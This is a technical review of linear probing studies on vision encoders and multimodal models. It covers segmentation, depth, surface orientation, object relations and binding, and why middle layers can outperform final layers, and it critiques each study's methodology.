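Linear segmentation tests for object identity and location together. A single linear classifier reads each patch token and gives it a label such as "wall", "floor" or "refrigerator". The labels form a coarse map, which the researcher enlarges to the size of the image and compares with outlines drawn by people. Suppose a microwave covers four patches and the probe labels six patches "microwave", three of them correctly. Three patches are in both sets and seven are in at least one, so the intersection over union is 3/7, or about 43%.

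The classifier applies the same weights at every position and predicts only a label for each token. The location comes from knowing which token it is reading. A high score therefore shows that information about the refrigerator stays in the tokens on the refrigerator. It doesn't show that those tokens encode their own coordinates, which the position probe of Darcet and colleagues tests. Segmentation is also a stricter test than object presence. Khajuria and colleagues could often identify a microwave from the token on a nearby cup, but a segmentation probe must not label that cup "microwave".

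Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, trained a separate linear segmentation probe at every stage of multimodal models built like those in the driving study, from the vision encoder through the projector to the language model. They combined the same language model with each of three encoders and trained the probes on ADE20K, with 150 classes. The scores are mIoU in percent.

| Encoder | End of encoder | After projector | Best language-model layer |
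|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.4 | 33.2 | 40.7 |
| DINOv2 | 45.6 | 42.9 | 44.5 |
| SigLIP | 38.7 | 31.4 | 35.4 |

DINOv2, which was trained without text, is the best of the three encoders at labelling what is in each part of an image. Encoders trained with text tended to do better on scene categories, so the best encoder for one task isn't necessarily the best for the other.

The projector lowers the score for every encoder, and the language model then recovers some or all of the loss. With CLIP, the score ends up over 6 points above the encoder's. The longer vectors in the language model give the probe more weights, which might explain part of that lead but not the recovery after the projector, whose output vectors are just as long. Picking the best layer and training epoch on the images used for scoring also makes the scores slightly too high. Wu and colleagues also found the recovery on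 two other segmentation datasets and in two multimodal models of different design.

The recovery can't come from the user's question, because the image tokens come before it and the language model lets each token attend only to earlier ones. To test whether it comes from attention between patches, the researchers looked at images where the probe mistook patches of ceiling for sky. When they blocked all attention from image tokens to the tokens labelled "sky", the mistakes disappeared in earlier layers. More of the mistakes remained when they instead blocked attention to the tokens labelled "ceiling". The same happened with other confusions, such as road mistaken for grass. Patches with the right label thus help to correct their neighbours, but this can't restore fine detail that the encoder has already lost.

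Reading order also affects the score. The language model receives the patches row by row from the top left, so the first patch can't draw on any other part of the image. With the CLIP encoder, the probe labelled this patch correctly 62% of the time. Accuracy rose to 76% when Wu and colleagues trained a version in which all image tokens can attend to one another, but the advantage shrank quickly over the next patches. A segmentation map from inside a language model can therefore be less accurate in its top left corner even if the vision encoder represents that corner as well as any other.

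## Can a probe recover depth, surfaces and relations between objects?

Linear probes can estimate a patch's distance from the camera and nearly always identify which of two regions is farther away, even when the encoder was trained without distance data. The evidence is weaker for surface orientation and for relations such as support. Those scores depend a good deal on how researchers combine two regions into one probe input, and they could partly reflect the usual layout of a room.

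### The targets

For scene depth, the label of a patch is the average distance of its pixels from the camera. For surface orientation, the label is three numbers that describe the surface normal, an arrow of length one that points straight out of the surface. If the axes point right, up and towards the camera, a floor seen by a level camera has the normal (0, 1, 0), and a wall directly facing the camera has (0, 0, 1). The error is the angle between the predicted arrow and the true one.

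A relation such as "the bottle is on the table" is labeled yes or no for a pair of regions. "Left of" is the simplest relation because it depends only on where the two regions are in the image, and a probe can read position from most patch tokens. Support and occlusion (one object partly hiding another) also depend on what the regions contain.

### From two regions to one input

Researchers first average the patch tokens inside each region's outline, which gives a vector v_A for region A and v_B for region B. They then combine the two, often by subtraction. This suits questions about order. If w · v estimates a region's distance, then

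w · (v_A − v_B) = w · v_A − w · v_B

is positive exactly when the estimate for A is larger. "Left of" works the same way, with horizontal position instead of distance.

Subtraction doesn't suit questions about which things belong together. Suppose cup 1 stands on table 1 and cup 2 on table 2, and write f(A, B) = w · v_A − w · v_B + b for the probe's score. Then

f(cup 1, table 1) + f(cup 2, table 2) = f(cup 1, table 2) + f(cup 2, table 1)

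because both sides add up the same terms. If the probe gives both true pairs a positive score, at least one false pair must also get one. The probe can learn that cups tend to rest on things and that tables tend to hold things up, but it can't match each cup to its table.

Taking the absolute difference in each channel, |v_A − v_B|, avoids this. If a channel is 0.9 on one piece of floor, 0.8 on another and 0.2 on a drawer, the difference is 0.1 between the two pieces of floor and 0.7 between the first piece and the drawer. With a negative weight on this channel, a smaller difference raises the score for "same surface". Multiplying the two vectors channel by channel also lets the probe compare regions. Both are nonlinear steps that the researcher adds before the linear probe, so a good score shows only that the relation is easy to compute from the two regions, and the encoder may not have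 computed it already.

### Seven questions about pairs of regions

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2024), Zhan, Zheng and colleagues used both kinds of difference to ask seven questions about real photographs. Each question had 400 training images, 100 validation images and up to 1,000 test images, with equal numbers of true and false pairs. They trained linear support vector machines on different layers of each network and used the validation images to choose the layer and the penalty.

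The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe ranks a random true pair above a random false one. Guessing gives 50%. Stable Diffusion is an image generator trained to remove noise from images.

| Question | Input | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are A and B on the same plane? | Absolute difference | 92.3 | 94.5 | 96.3 |
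| Are they on perpendicular planes? | Absolute difference | 71.8 | 82.1 | 86.0 |
| Are they made of the same material? | Absolute difference | 78.7 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| Does B support A? | Signed difference | 90.6 | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Is one the shadow of the other? | Absolute difference | 94.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Are they parts of one object, separated by occlusion? | Absolute difference | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
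| Is A farther away than B? | Signed difference | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion represent scene geometry, support, shadows and depth well, and material and occlusion less well. They add that the weaker results could mean either that the networks don't model these properties or that a linear probe can't extract them.

The questions differ in difficulty, which makes the scores hard to compare. For scene depth, the researchers kept only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. For the same-plane question, they cut each plane into several regions, so two pieces of one floor usually share a colour and a texture. The perpendicular-plane question is a better test of orientation, because two walls that meet in a corner can look alike. Scores on that question are much lower.

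The support score calls for even more caution because it comes from a signed difference between the two regions' vectors, so the probe mostly has to rely on how likely each region is to rest on something or to hold something up. Scaling the vectors to unit length, as Zhan and colleagues do, may ease this limit, but the probe still isn't a good test of which table a cup stands on.

Results on shadows show how much the choice of input matters. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) took its shadow task from the same dataset but used the signed difference. A linear probe on DINOv2 then did little better than guessing, as expected from the sum above when an image has several objects and shadows. A small nonlinear network given the same input was right 84% of the time, so the input contained the information, but a linear probe couldn't use it.

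### Do two patches belong to the same object?

A similar problem affects probes for whether two patches are part of one object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, compared several probes on pairs of patch tokens x and y from ADE20K photographs. Their linear probe computes σ(w · x + w · y + b), and their best probe is quadratic:

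σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

Here W₁ and W₂ each reduce a token to a shorter vector. The probe multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. If an entry is positive for patches of one chair and negative for patches of another, its product is positive when both patches are from the same chair and negative when they are from different chairs.

| Encoder | Best accuracy of the quadratic probe |
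|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 90.2% |
| Vision transformer trained with labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | 82.9% |
| MAE (trained to fill in masked patches) | 76.3% |
| Always answering "different" | 72.6% |

The quadratic probe also did better than a probe that predicted each patch's object class and then compared the two classes. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can tell apart two objects of the same class, such as two identical cars. They also conclude from the linear probe's lower accuracy that the network represents the relation in quadratic form. The lower accuracy is weak evidence for this, because the linear probe's sum of two scores can't match patches to objects, however the encoder represents them.

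Patches of the same object also tend to be close together, so a probe could gain accuracy from distance alone. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026), which extends the test to DINOv3, notes that object size, object class and the distance between patches are all correlated in natural images. A baseline that uses only the distance between the two patches would therefore be fairer than one that always answers "different", which is too easy to beat.

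### Boundaries and scene depth in one vision transformer

*From Edges to Depth*, an April 2026 study, probes every layer of a single encoder for boundaries and depth. The encoder is a ViT-B/16, the base-size vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, trained only to classify images into about 21,000 classes. One probe predicts whether a patch overlaps a boundary that most human annotators marked in BSDS500, a set of 500 photographs with hand-drawn contours. The other predicts the patch's average distance from the camera in NYUv2, using 675 photographs for training and 654 for testing.

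The table shows results for the linear probes. Layer 0 is the input to the first block. The study divides distances by 10 metres, so its best mean absolute error of 0.0875 corresponds to 0.875 m.

| Layer | Boundaries, trained (average precision) | Boundaries, random weights | Scene-depth error, trained | Scene-depth error, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.127 m | 1.195 m |
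| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 m | 1.111 m |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.878 m | 1.094 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 m | 1.122 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.992 m | 1.091 m |

Training makes both properties easier to read. At layer 8, the scene-depth error is 22% lower than with random weights. The random network still does well on boundaries compared with chance, which is an average precision of about 0.34 because about a third of the test patches contain a boundary.

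The study's main claim is that probes do best on boundaries at layers 5 to 6 and on scene depth at layer 8. But the scene-depth error is the same at layers 5 and 8 to the precision reported, so these peaks don't establish an order. The study's nonlinear probes don't establish one either, because they do best on boundaries at layers 6 and 7 and on scene depth at layer 6.

The early layers provide better evidence that probes can recover boundaries before depth. By layer 3, average precision on boundaries has risen to 0.817, completing about 96% of its climb from layer 0 to its peak, while the scene-depth error has made only 20% of its total fall. The error drops from 1.076 m to 0.887 m in the next layer, so depth seems to lag by about one layer rather than two or three.

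At the last layer, the advantage over random weights almost disappears for boundaries. For scene depth, about 40% of the advantage at layer 8 remains, so the last layer still contains learned information about distance. The study describes both signals as collapsing at this layer, which fits the boundary result better than the depth result.

### What removing the probe's direction measures

The study also tests whether scene depth lies along a single direction of activation space, given by the probe's weights w. It removes that direction from every patch token h,

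h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ, with ŵ = w / ‖w‖

and applies the probe again. The error rises by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. Removing a random direction instead changes it by less than 1% according to the paper, although its own results show a rise of about 9% at layer 0 and nearly 2% at layer 6.

This result follows almost entirely from the arithmetic. Because (h · ŵ)(w · ŵ) equals w · h, the probe's output after the removal is

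w · h′ + b = w · h − w · h + b = b

The probe now predicts the same distance, b, for every patch in every photograph. How much the error rises depends on how far b is from typical distances, not on how much information the layer has lost. At layer 0 the error reaches 2.85 m, more than twice that of the probe on random weights. The random directions have little effect because, in 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w.

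A new probe trained on the remaining 767 dimensions would show whether they still contain information about distance. Even if they didn't, a test that measures how well scene depth can be decoded wouldn't show that the network relies on it to classify images. The paper acknowledges this and notes that one would have to measure the effect on the classification output.

The study's second intervention uses 20 pairs of photographs with very different distances. It replaces the component of a token's activation along the probe's direction with the corresponding component from the other photograph. It then measures how far the outputs of probes at later layers shift towards the other photograph's distances, with a full shift counting as 1.

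| Layer changed | One layer later | Two layers later | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 |

The paper interprets the decline as evidence that the network partly recomputes scene depth at each layer instead of passing it along. The decline may also occur because each layer's probe reads along a different direction. A transformer block adds its result to its input, so the inserted change can remain in the activations even if the next probe misses much of it. Measuring the angles between the probes would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment again measures a probe's prediction, so it doesn't test classification either.

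### Newer encoders and larger "linear" probes

Danier and colleagues compared 20 networks by training a linear probe to predict scene depth from each network's last-layer patch tokens. They counted a pixel as correct if the predicted and true distances differed by a factor of less than 1.25.

| Network | Pixels correct on NYUv2 |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 58.7% |
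| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 70.7% |
| SigLIP | 73.7% |
| DINOv2 | 87.8% |
| Depth Anything v2 (trained to predict distances) | 94.1% |

DINOv2 comes surprisingly close to Depth Anything v2, which was trained on depth but started from DINOv2's weights. CLIP's low score may be specific to its last layer, since a probe on the same patch tokens got under 1% accuracy on ImageNet, where CLIP normally does well using its class token. The OpenCLIP encoder that Zhan and colleagues tested ordered regions by distance almost perfectly at layer 32 of 48, but that is a different model and an easier task.

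Linear probes have also recovered scene depth from a latent diffusion model, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), the probes were accurate, especially in the later steps of removing noise, but did substantially worse on a model with random weights.

*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (July 2026) introduced LingBot-Vision, an encoder with about 1.1 billion parameters trained without labels. In its developers' own comparison, a linear layer on its frozen patch tokens predicts depth on NYUv2 with a root-mean-square error of 0.296 m, against 0.307 m for V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.309 m for the largest DINOv3.

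The encoder learns to fill in masked patches and to predict line segments along the boundaries in an image. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet photographs, adding the boundary task reduced the linear probe's error from 0.474 m to 0.446 m. Masking the boundary patches without predicting the segments gave an error of 0.481 m, so the gain came from learning to predict the segments. This fits the idea that boundaries help an encoder represent scene depth, though the experiment tested a change in training, not the order of the layers.

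These errors are far below the 1.22 m that *From Edges to Depth* reports on the same measure, but the encoders account for only part of the difference. Benchmarks often use much more training data and a more flexible probe. *Growing to See* (2026), for example, trains on 24,230 frames instead of 675 photographs. Its "linear" probe computes 256 scores z_k at each position and turns them into a distance by

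distance = Σ c_k a_k / Σ a_k, with a_k = max(0, z_k) + 0.1

where the c_k are 256 fixed distances between 0.001 and 10 m. Setting negative scores to zero and dividing by the sum are both nonlinear steps. On tokens of 768 numbers, such a probe has about 197,000 parameters, as many as the nonlinear probe in *From Edges to Depth*. It is in effect a network with one hidden layer whose output weights are fixed. A low error from it shows that scene depth is easy to extract, but not that a weighted sum of activations is enough.

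*DINOv3* uses a protocol closer to an ordinary probe. It passes the patch tokens through a trained normalisation layer and then a linear layer, and tests several learning rates and penalties for every encoder.

### Trained decoders and retrained encoders

Tests of surface orientation often train a much larger network than a linear probe on top of the encoder. *MuM* (2025) uses a linear probe for scene depth, but for surface normals it trains a DPT decoder, which combines features from several layers through many nonlinear steps. With this decoder, DINOv3 has an error of 22.5 degrees. The decoder can compute orientation from edges and textures itself, so the result shows how useful the features are, not whether orientation is linearly accessible. *Splat and Distill* (2026) uses linear probing for surface normals, on small and base-size encoders derived from DINOv2.

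The choice of decoder also changes scene-depth scores. Danier and colleagues report generally lower accuracy than an earlier study of similar encoders. They suggest this is partly because the earlier study applied a DPT-like decoder to several layers.

Some tests also train part of the encoder, so they measure how well it can learn a property, whereas a probe measures what it already represents. Goyal and colleagues retrained the last stage of their ResNet-50 for surface normals. Danier and colleagues fine-tuned part of DINOv2's last layer on tasks related to scene depth and then fitted a new linear probe. Accuracy on NYUv2 was 87.8% before fine-tuning and 87.1% after it, but reached 88.5% when the probe received the old and new features together.

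### What the usual layout of a room gives away

Indoor pictures tend to share a layout, so a probe can predict distances fairly well from image position alone. Suppose patches in the bottom row are 1.5 m away on average and those in the top row 3.5 m. In a kitchen where the true distances are 1.6 m and 3.2 m, a probe that predicted these averages would be off by only 0.1 m and 0.3 m.

The baseline for recovering depth is a map of the average distance at each position in the training photographs. Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014) compared their own network with this map in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*.

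*From Edges to Depth* attributes the performance of its random-weight control to position, because even an untrained transformer receives position embeddings. This is plausible, but the random network also receives the pixels, so its score reflects both. Using the average depth map as a baseline would isolate the effect of position.

Danier and colleagues use an equivalent baseline for pairs of regions. They replace the encoder's features at each pixel with the pixel's row and column. Averaging over a region then gives the region's centre, and subtracting two averages gives the direction and distance from one centre to the other. The probe receives no other information about the regions.

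They apply it to six tasks based on cues that people use to judge distance. All six use nonlinear probes, so DINOv2's scores don't measure linear accessibility, but the table shows how well a probe can score using position alone.

| Task | Coordinates only | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the horizon | 5.7% | 79.1% |
| Match a shadow to its object | 56.0% | 84.0% |
| Tell whether an object is partly hidden | 55.6% | 79.9% |
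| Find the point where parallel lines converge | 46.0% | 94.5% |
| Tell which object is larger in reality | 61.5% | 83.6% |
| Tell which region of a textured surface is nearer | 53.1% | 80.3% |

Guessing gives about 50% on the four yes-or-no tasks, so position helps little there. It helps much more with finding the point where lines converge. Without any input from the image, the probe gets close enough to the right point in almost half the photographs, and one of the older convolutional networks scores only 47.5% on this task.

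The baseline for textured surfaces is low by design. The researchers rendered each surface from above at an angle, so the region higher in the image would always have been farther away. They flipped images at random so that a region's height no longer predicted its distance.

Zhan and colleagues compare their probes only with random guessing. In an image of an ordinary room, the higher of two regions is often farther away, and an object usually appears just above whatever supports it. A probe given only the regions' coordinates would probably score well above 50% on both questions. The 99.7% for scene depth and 92.8% for support therefore don't show how much DINOv2's features contribute beyond position.

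A probe can also use regularities other than position. A photograph doesn't fix the absolute scale of a scene, since a dollhouse and a full-sized room can produce the same image. When Eigen and colleagues corrected only the average log distance of each of their network's predictions, the error fell from 0.28 to 0.22, so overall scale matters a good deal. A probe could estimate that scale from the scene category, because bathrooms are usually smaller than lecture halls, or from an object's class, because photographers often stand at similar distances from refrigerators. Comparing the probe with average depth maps for each scene category and average distances for each object class would test how much of its success comes from such associations.

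## Why do middle layers sometimes do better than the last layer?

Middle layers sometimes do better most likely because the last layers of an encoder adapt their activations to the training task, which makes other properties harder to read. This effect seems to be stronger for unfamiliar images. It also occurs without autoregressive training, which has been suggested as another cause. Part of the advantage of earlier layers also comes from how the probe gets its input, because a probe on the last layer can miss information that is still in that layer's patch tokens.

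### How a property becomes harder to read

Two results from earlier sections suggest that the last layers specialise in the network's training task. Probe scores fell in the last stage of the jigsaw network, and in one vision transformer the probe for scene depth did better at layer 8 than at layer 12. In both cases, the probe predicted something that the network had not learned to output.

Training a network to name objects doesn't reward it for distinguishing between two photographs of microwaves. Late in training, its last layers tend to move the representations of all images in a class towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Differences within a class, such as where the microwave stands, become small compared with differences between classes.

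A probe can do better on a middle layer even when both layers encode a property linearly, because the last layer may require much larger weights. Let c be +1 for a microwave and −1 for a refrigerator, and let p be +1 if the object is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose two channels of a middle layer contain c + p and c − p, and two channels of the last layer contain 5c + 0.1p and 5c − 0.1p. In both layers, subtracting the second channel from the first leaves only a multiple of p. After standardisation, a probe for p needs weights of about ±0.7 on the middle layer and ±25 on the last. The squared weights sum to 1 for the middle layer and about 1,250 for the last, so a regularisation penalty that hardly affects the first probe can make the second much less accurate. Larger weights also amplify any noise in the channels.

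In 2023, Masarczyk and colleagues described a related pattern called the tunnel effect, in which later layers compress classes that earlier layers have already made linearly separable. This compression lowers accuracy on unfamiliar images. Odonnat and colleagues point out that most of this work examined networks trained for one task, not large general-purpose encoders.

### Three encoders with different training

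*Perception Encoder* compares the layers of three large encoders. The paper's own contrastive encoder learned to match images with their captions, AIMv2 learned to generate image patches and text, and DINOv2 was trained without text.

This comparison doesn't use linear probes. For classification, the researchers trained an attention block on each layer's tokens. For answering questions about images, they trained a small network to connect the layer to a language model, which they also fine-tuned. They used large decoders for object detection and scene depth, and for tracking they matched patch tokens between video frames without any training. The results therefore show how useful a layer is to a fairly powerful system. The paper's curves also show each task's scores rescaled to the range between the lowest and highest among the three encoders, so a steep fall may be small in absolute terms.

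Each encoder does best in layers near its output on tasks similar to its training, and in earlier layers on other tasks. AIMv2 peaks early on detection and tracking, and DINOv2 does on answering questions about images. The contrastive encoder's middle layers come close to AIMv2 on language tasks and to DINOv2 on spatial tasks, but its performance on most tasks drops quickly towards the last layer. In its largest, 50-layer version, performance peaks at layer 32 for tracking and at around layer 40 for detection and scene depth.

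A smaller experiment shows how much the choice of layer depends on the task. The researchers connected a language model to three layers of the contrastive encoder and trained the encoder further in each case.

| Layer connected | Questions about documents and charts | Captioning | Questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 |

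The last layer scores over 9 points lower than layer 47 on documents and charts, but it is the best of the three layers for captioning. This makes sense for an encoder that was trained on captions.

### The last layers as a decoder

*Perception Encoder* explains the decline by treating the last layers as a decoder. Contrastive training compares one vector per image with one vector per caption, so the network has to turn its patch tokens into a single vector. According to the paper, the last layers do this, and the more general features are in earlier layers.

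The evidence comes from a series of changes to the training of a smaller model, ViT-L/14. Together, the changes raised the best layer's detection score by almost 10 points over ordinary CLIP training, while the last layer stopped improving after the first change. Two of the changes, larger batches and a different optimiser, help the model match images with captions but did not improve detection. The researchers estimate from the position of the best layer that the decoder takes up six layers in the final ViT-L/14, but this is rough because they tested only even-numbered layers and one task.

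In the 50-layer model, patch tokens mostly attend to nearby patches up to layer 32. At layer 33, a few background tokens become global tokens, to which every other token attends. They resemble the high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2. Tracking depends on matching individual patches, which explains why its performance peaks just before the global tokens appear. Detection and scene depth peak several layers later, probably because their trained decoders can use the global information.

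By this second definition, the decoder is 18 layers long, although detection peaks only about 10 layers before the end. So "decoder" usefully describes what the last layers do, but properties don't all become harder to read after the same layer.

The best evidence for specialisation comes from changing the training task. The researchers removed the last three layers of the 50-layer encoder and trained the rest together with a language model on 70 million examples. The last remaining layer then performed best in every category of language task, including finding the object that a phrase describes, even though the new training data contained no examples of that task. Which layer is best thus depends on what the network learned to output, and further training can change it.

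### Is autoregressive training the cause?

An autoregressive model learns to predict each part of a sequence, such as a word or an image patch, from the parts before it. Its last layers might be poor at describing the whole input because their task is to predict the next part.

Skean and colleagues (2025) concluded that autoregressive training causes middle layers to do better than the last layer, according to *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026). Skean and colleagues found that middle layers of language models consistently beat the last layer. In vision transformers, performance rose towards the last layer, except in AIM, the predecessor of AIMv2 and the only autoregressive vision model they tested.

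Odonnat and colleagues object that the vision experiments used only ImageNet, which was part of the tested models' training data. A network trained on those photographs is likely to do well on them at its last layer, whatever its training task.

Later evidence also counts against autoregression as the main cause in vision. Neither DINOv2 nor the contrastive encoder in *Perception Encoder* is autoregressive, yet in both, middle layers do better on some tasks. In the larger follow-up study by Odonnat and colleagues, middle layers clearly beat the last one on Quickdraw, a collection of simple line drawings, in all four model families, of which only AIMv2 is autoregressive. The four include DINOv3, whose accuracy on ImageNet rises smoothly up to the last layer.

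Autoregression could still make the decline larger. The follow-up also probed nine language models, all autoregressive, and their best layers were 50% to 70% of the way through the network, whereas the best location in the vision models was most often in the final layer. But language models differ from vision encoders in many other ways, and AIMv2, which is also autoregressive, doesn't stand out from the other vision models. Autoregression is better seen as one of several training tasks that the last layers can specialise in.

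### Are unfamiliar images the cause?

Odonnat and colleagues attribute the better performance of middle layers to distribution shift, a difference between the images used to train the encoder and those used for the probe. In their first study, from March 2026, they probed the class token at every layer of a base-size vision transformer trained with labels on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They used 11 datasets, including flowers, pets, sketches and small photographs with added blur or noise.

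The study estimated shift indirectly, by fine-tuning the whole network on each dataset and treating lower accuracy as a sign of greater shift. On datasets with high fine-tuning accuracy, such as flowers, the last layers of the original network still had strong probe scores. The lower the fine-tuning accuracy, the worse the last layers scored relative to the middle layers. In the fine-tuned networks, probe accuracy rose all the way to the last layer.

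The comparison with fine-tuned networks can't separate the effects of distribution shift and specialisation. Fine-tuning makes the images familiar, but it also trains the last layers to predict the same labels as the probe. Either change could explain why the last layer becomes the best. How the datasets should be sorted is also uncertain, because heavy noise destroys information and would lower accuracy even in a network trained on noisy images.

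A better test keeps the labels fixed and changes only the images. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, also comes in artificially damaged versions, and the follow-up fitted separate probes to the clean images and to three of the damaged versions. For the 307-million-parameter model in each family, the table shows how many percentage points better the probe for each set of images did at the best location in the network than at the output of the last block.

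| Images | ViT trained with labels | DINOv2 | AIMv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Low contrast | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Motion blur | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Speckle noise | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

The gains mostly grow with the damage even though the ten classes stay the same, which supports distribution shift as a separate influence. Some of this growth may have other causes, since the probes for damaged images were trained on 8,000 images instead of 50,000. DINOv3 gains almost nothing. The number of pretraining images can't explain this by itself, because AIMv2 saw about three times as many as DINOv3 and still gains 4.4 points on speckle noise. Gains of about a point could be luck, because there were 2,000 test images and the best location was chosen on those same images.

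In another test, the researchers trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and applied them to damaged ones. As the damage grew more severe, the best probes came from earlier layers. This result combines two effects, because the damaged images differ from both the encoder's training data and the images used to fit the probes.

### Difficult datasets and larger gains

The follow-up contains over 144,000 linear probes, about 90,000 of them on vision models. For a probe at layer ℓ and operation m within the block, Odonnat and colleagues define the gain as

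g(ℓ, m) = acc(ℓ, m) − acc(last layer, block output)

where acc is accuracy on the test images. They then take three maxima:

G_layer = max over ℓ of g(ℓ, block output)

G_module = max over m of g(last layer, m)

G_joint = max over ℓ and m of g(ℓ, m)

The first measures the gain from changing only the layer, the second from changing only the operation, and the third from changing both. G_joint reaches about 10 percentage points on some datasets and is close to zero on others.

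They measure a dataset's difficulty by the average error of probes on the last block's output across all 15 vision models. Over the 18 datasets, difficulty has a rank correlation of 0.87 with G_joint. They take this to suggest that other locations matter more when the new data differ from the training data.

The correlation is weaker evidence for that than it seems. If the usual probe is already right on 99.6% of the images, a probe at another location can gain at most 0.4 points, so easy datasets must have small gains. Difficulty also has causes other than unfamiliar images. For example, the usual probe of the largest DINOv3 scores about the same on three quite different datasets.

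| Dataset | Output of last block | Best location | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of aircraft, 100 types | 84.7% | 90.5% | 5.8 |
| Clip art, 345 classes | 87.0% | 87.3% | 0.3 |
| Paintings, 345 classes | 84.4% | 84.6% | 0.2 |

The gain from using a middle layer is largest when the probe has to distinguish similar aircraft, rather than on clip art and paintings, where an unusual visual style would matter most. This fits specialisation in the last layer better than unfamiliar images as the main cause. The last layer may have lost small details, such as the shape of an engine, that matter little for telling aircraft from other things.

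The March study calls distribution shift the primary cause. The follow-up takes the more defensible position that its findings are observational, not causal, because the model families also differ in architecture, training task and data.

The 18 datasets include neither Places nor SUN397, so any conclusion about scene categories is an inference. Scene probes should probably do well at or near the last layer on ordinary photographs, but earlier layers might work better for unusual views or fine distinctions, such as between a pond and a lake.

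### A better place within the last layer

The gain sometimes comes from probing a different point within a transformer block rather than from changing layers. Odonnat and colleagues use the term "feedforward activation" for the values just after the nonlinear function between a block's two linear maps. Probing these values worked best in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, while probing the block's output worked best in only 5.9%.

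For example, a probe on the last block of the 307-million-parameter ViT recognises dishes in Food-101 with 73.2% accuracy from the block's output and 80.5% from the feedforward activation. The best location in the network gives 82.0%, so probing the feedforward activation instead of the output of the last block gains 7.3 of the possible 8.8 points.

On average, choosing the best layer while still reading the block's output recovers 31.9% of G_joint. Always reading the last layer's feedforward activation recovers 41.9% without any search, and choosing the best layer for that activation recovers 78.1%. The choice of layer and the choice of activation therefore both matter. However, always reading the last layer's feedforward activation lowers average accuracy on the base-size ViT from 61.8% to 55.2%.

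The feedforward activation is usually longer than the block's output, for example 4,096 numbers instead of 1,024, and the extra length alone could help a probe. To test this, the researchers probed the equally long vector just before the nonlinear function. It did worse than the block's output on average in all four families, so they conclude that length alone can't explain the advantage.

This control is too weak to support that conclusion. The longer vector is a linear function of the shorter one before it, so at most 1,024 of its 4,096 numbers are linearly independent, and a linear probe can't do anything with it that it couldn't do with the shorter vector. The nonlinear function makes the extra length useful. A fairer control would replace the learned linear map with a random one of the same size and keep the nonlinear function. If the probe still improved, the gain would come from having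 many nonlinear features, whether or not the network had learned them.

### What combining layers adds

If earlier layers hold information that the last layer lacks, a probe that receives all layers should do better than one that receives only the last. In Ciernik and colleagues' study, linear probes gained almost nothing from earlier layers on VOC2007, but the benefit was clearer across all 20 datasets. The study also used attention probes, which are not linear because they learn how much weight to give each vector. The table shows the average gain in balanced accuracy over a linear probe on the last layer's class token.

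| Input to the probe | Type of probe | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, class token and patch average | Linear | 1.3 |
| All layers, class tokens and patch averages | Linear | 3.8 |
| All layers, class tokens and patch averages | Attention | 5.5 |
| Last layer, class token and every patch token | Attention | 5.3 |

Adding the other layers raises the linear probe's average gain by 2.5 points, so they make some information easier to read. But an attention probe given every token of the last layer does almost as well as one given summaries of all layers. Much of the information that seems to be missing from the last layer is therefore missing only from its class token and patch average.

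Photographs of house numbers give the clearest example. A linear probe gains 6.9 points from adding the last layer's patch average and 24.4 points from adding all layers. The attention probe on the last layer's tokens gains 30.3 points, more than either kind of probe gains from the summaries of all layers. The digits are still readable from the last layer, but averaging over the image makes them hard to recover. Someone who compares only pooled vectors could wrongly conclude that deeper layers lose this information.

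Giving a linear probe more layers can also make it worse. On photographs of pets, a probe using all layers scored 2.0 points lower than one using only the class token. With two vectors of 768 numbers from each of 12 layers, a probe has 18,432 inputs, but the pet dataset has fewer than 4,000 training images, so the probe can easily fit chance patterns.

Ciernik and colleagues also looked at which layers their attention probes weighted most. For ordinary photographs, these were mostly the last layers. For satellite images and facial expressions, the weights shifted towards patch averages from middle layers. This agrees with the idea that earlier layers work better for unfamiliar images. But recognising an expression differs from the encoders' training tasks, so specialisation could produce the same result.

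### What counts as a middle layer

Researchers often call any layer before the last one a middle or intermediate layer. The best layers in these studies are at quite different fractions of the network's depth.

| Model and task | Best layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Base-size ViT, scene depth | 5 to 8 of 12 | 42–67% |
| Contrastive encoder, tracking | 32 of 50 | 64% |
| Contrastive encoder, detection and scene depth | About 40 of 50 | 80% |
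| Contrastive encoder, questions about images | 47 of 50 | 94% |

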